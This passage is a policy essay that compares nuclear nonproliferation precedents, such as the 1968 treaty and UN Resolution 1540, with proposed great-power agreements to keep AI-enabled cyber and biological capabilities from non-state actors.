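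The superpowers did have to make some concessions to deny other countries nuclear weapons, though. The United States dropped a plan for a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles, whose crews would have included West Germans. The 1967 drafts of the treaty mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, so countries without nuclear weapons demanded a binding duty to negotiate on it, as well as access to peaceful nuclear technology. In exchange for denial, the superpowers also promised restraint, though they later kept that promise poorly. On the day the treaty opened for signature in 1968, they announced that they would hold talks on limiting their own missiles.

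China was at first outside this bargain. It tested its first bomb in 1964, after American officials had sounded out Moscow about joint action against the Chinese programme, and it denounced the treaty as a superpower monopoly until it joined in 1992. Chinese scholars who warn about closed clubs have a historical reason to do so.

Resolution 1540 is even closer to today's AI rules, because it targeted non-state actors and left the permanent members' arsenals alone. President Bush called for such a resolution in September 2003. A month later, Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in February 2004 the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to supplying nuclear technology abroad. The five permanent members negotiated among themselves before they involved the rest of the Security Council, and China secured the removal of a reference to intercepting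 ships. Other governments complained that nuclear powers were making law for everyone, but the Council adopted the text unanimously in April.

The resolution shows that great powers can agree within months to deny weapons to non-state actors when they give up little by doing so. Khan, whose nuclear sales made it seem urgent, had run Pakistan's uranium enrichment laboratory. Pakistan's government denied authorising the sales, which would make him a non-state actor in those dealings, but the equipment and knowledge came from a government programme that rules covering only private laboratories would have missed.

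The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Zheng warns in the Brookings essays that the controls that kept nuclear weapons from private groups cannot simply be applied to AI. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants to produce, while a model can be copied in hours and companies sell access to powerful ones for a few hundred dollars. The nuclear powers also never had an industry that gave away its best designs, as Moonshot does with its model weights.

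The nuclear case also differs from the cyber one because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. American and Soviet officials could therefore discuss other countries' bombs without being under nuclear attack from each other. In cyberspace, the governments that would jointly deny tools to criminals are also breaking into each other's networks. Chan proposes that they share malicious users' prompts and behaviour. That would be useful against a gang, but it would also teach each intelligence service how the other country's companies detect intruders.

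The precedent transfers best to biological weapons. Both governments have already renounced them, so an agreement against AI-assisted bioterrorism would require neither to give up a lawful arsenal. They could also control a physical step, since most people who wanted to build a virus from a computer design would have to order synthetic DNA. O'Hanlon recommends screening those who seek to use advanced synthesis tools. Such screening could work somewhat like controls on uranium, and it could apply to an army's orders as well as a student's. Hackers need no comparable material, so a deal on cyberattacks would have to rest on promises about conduct, including the conduct of the states that made the deal.
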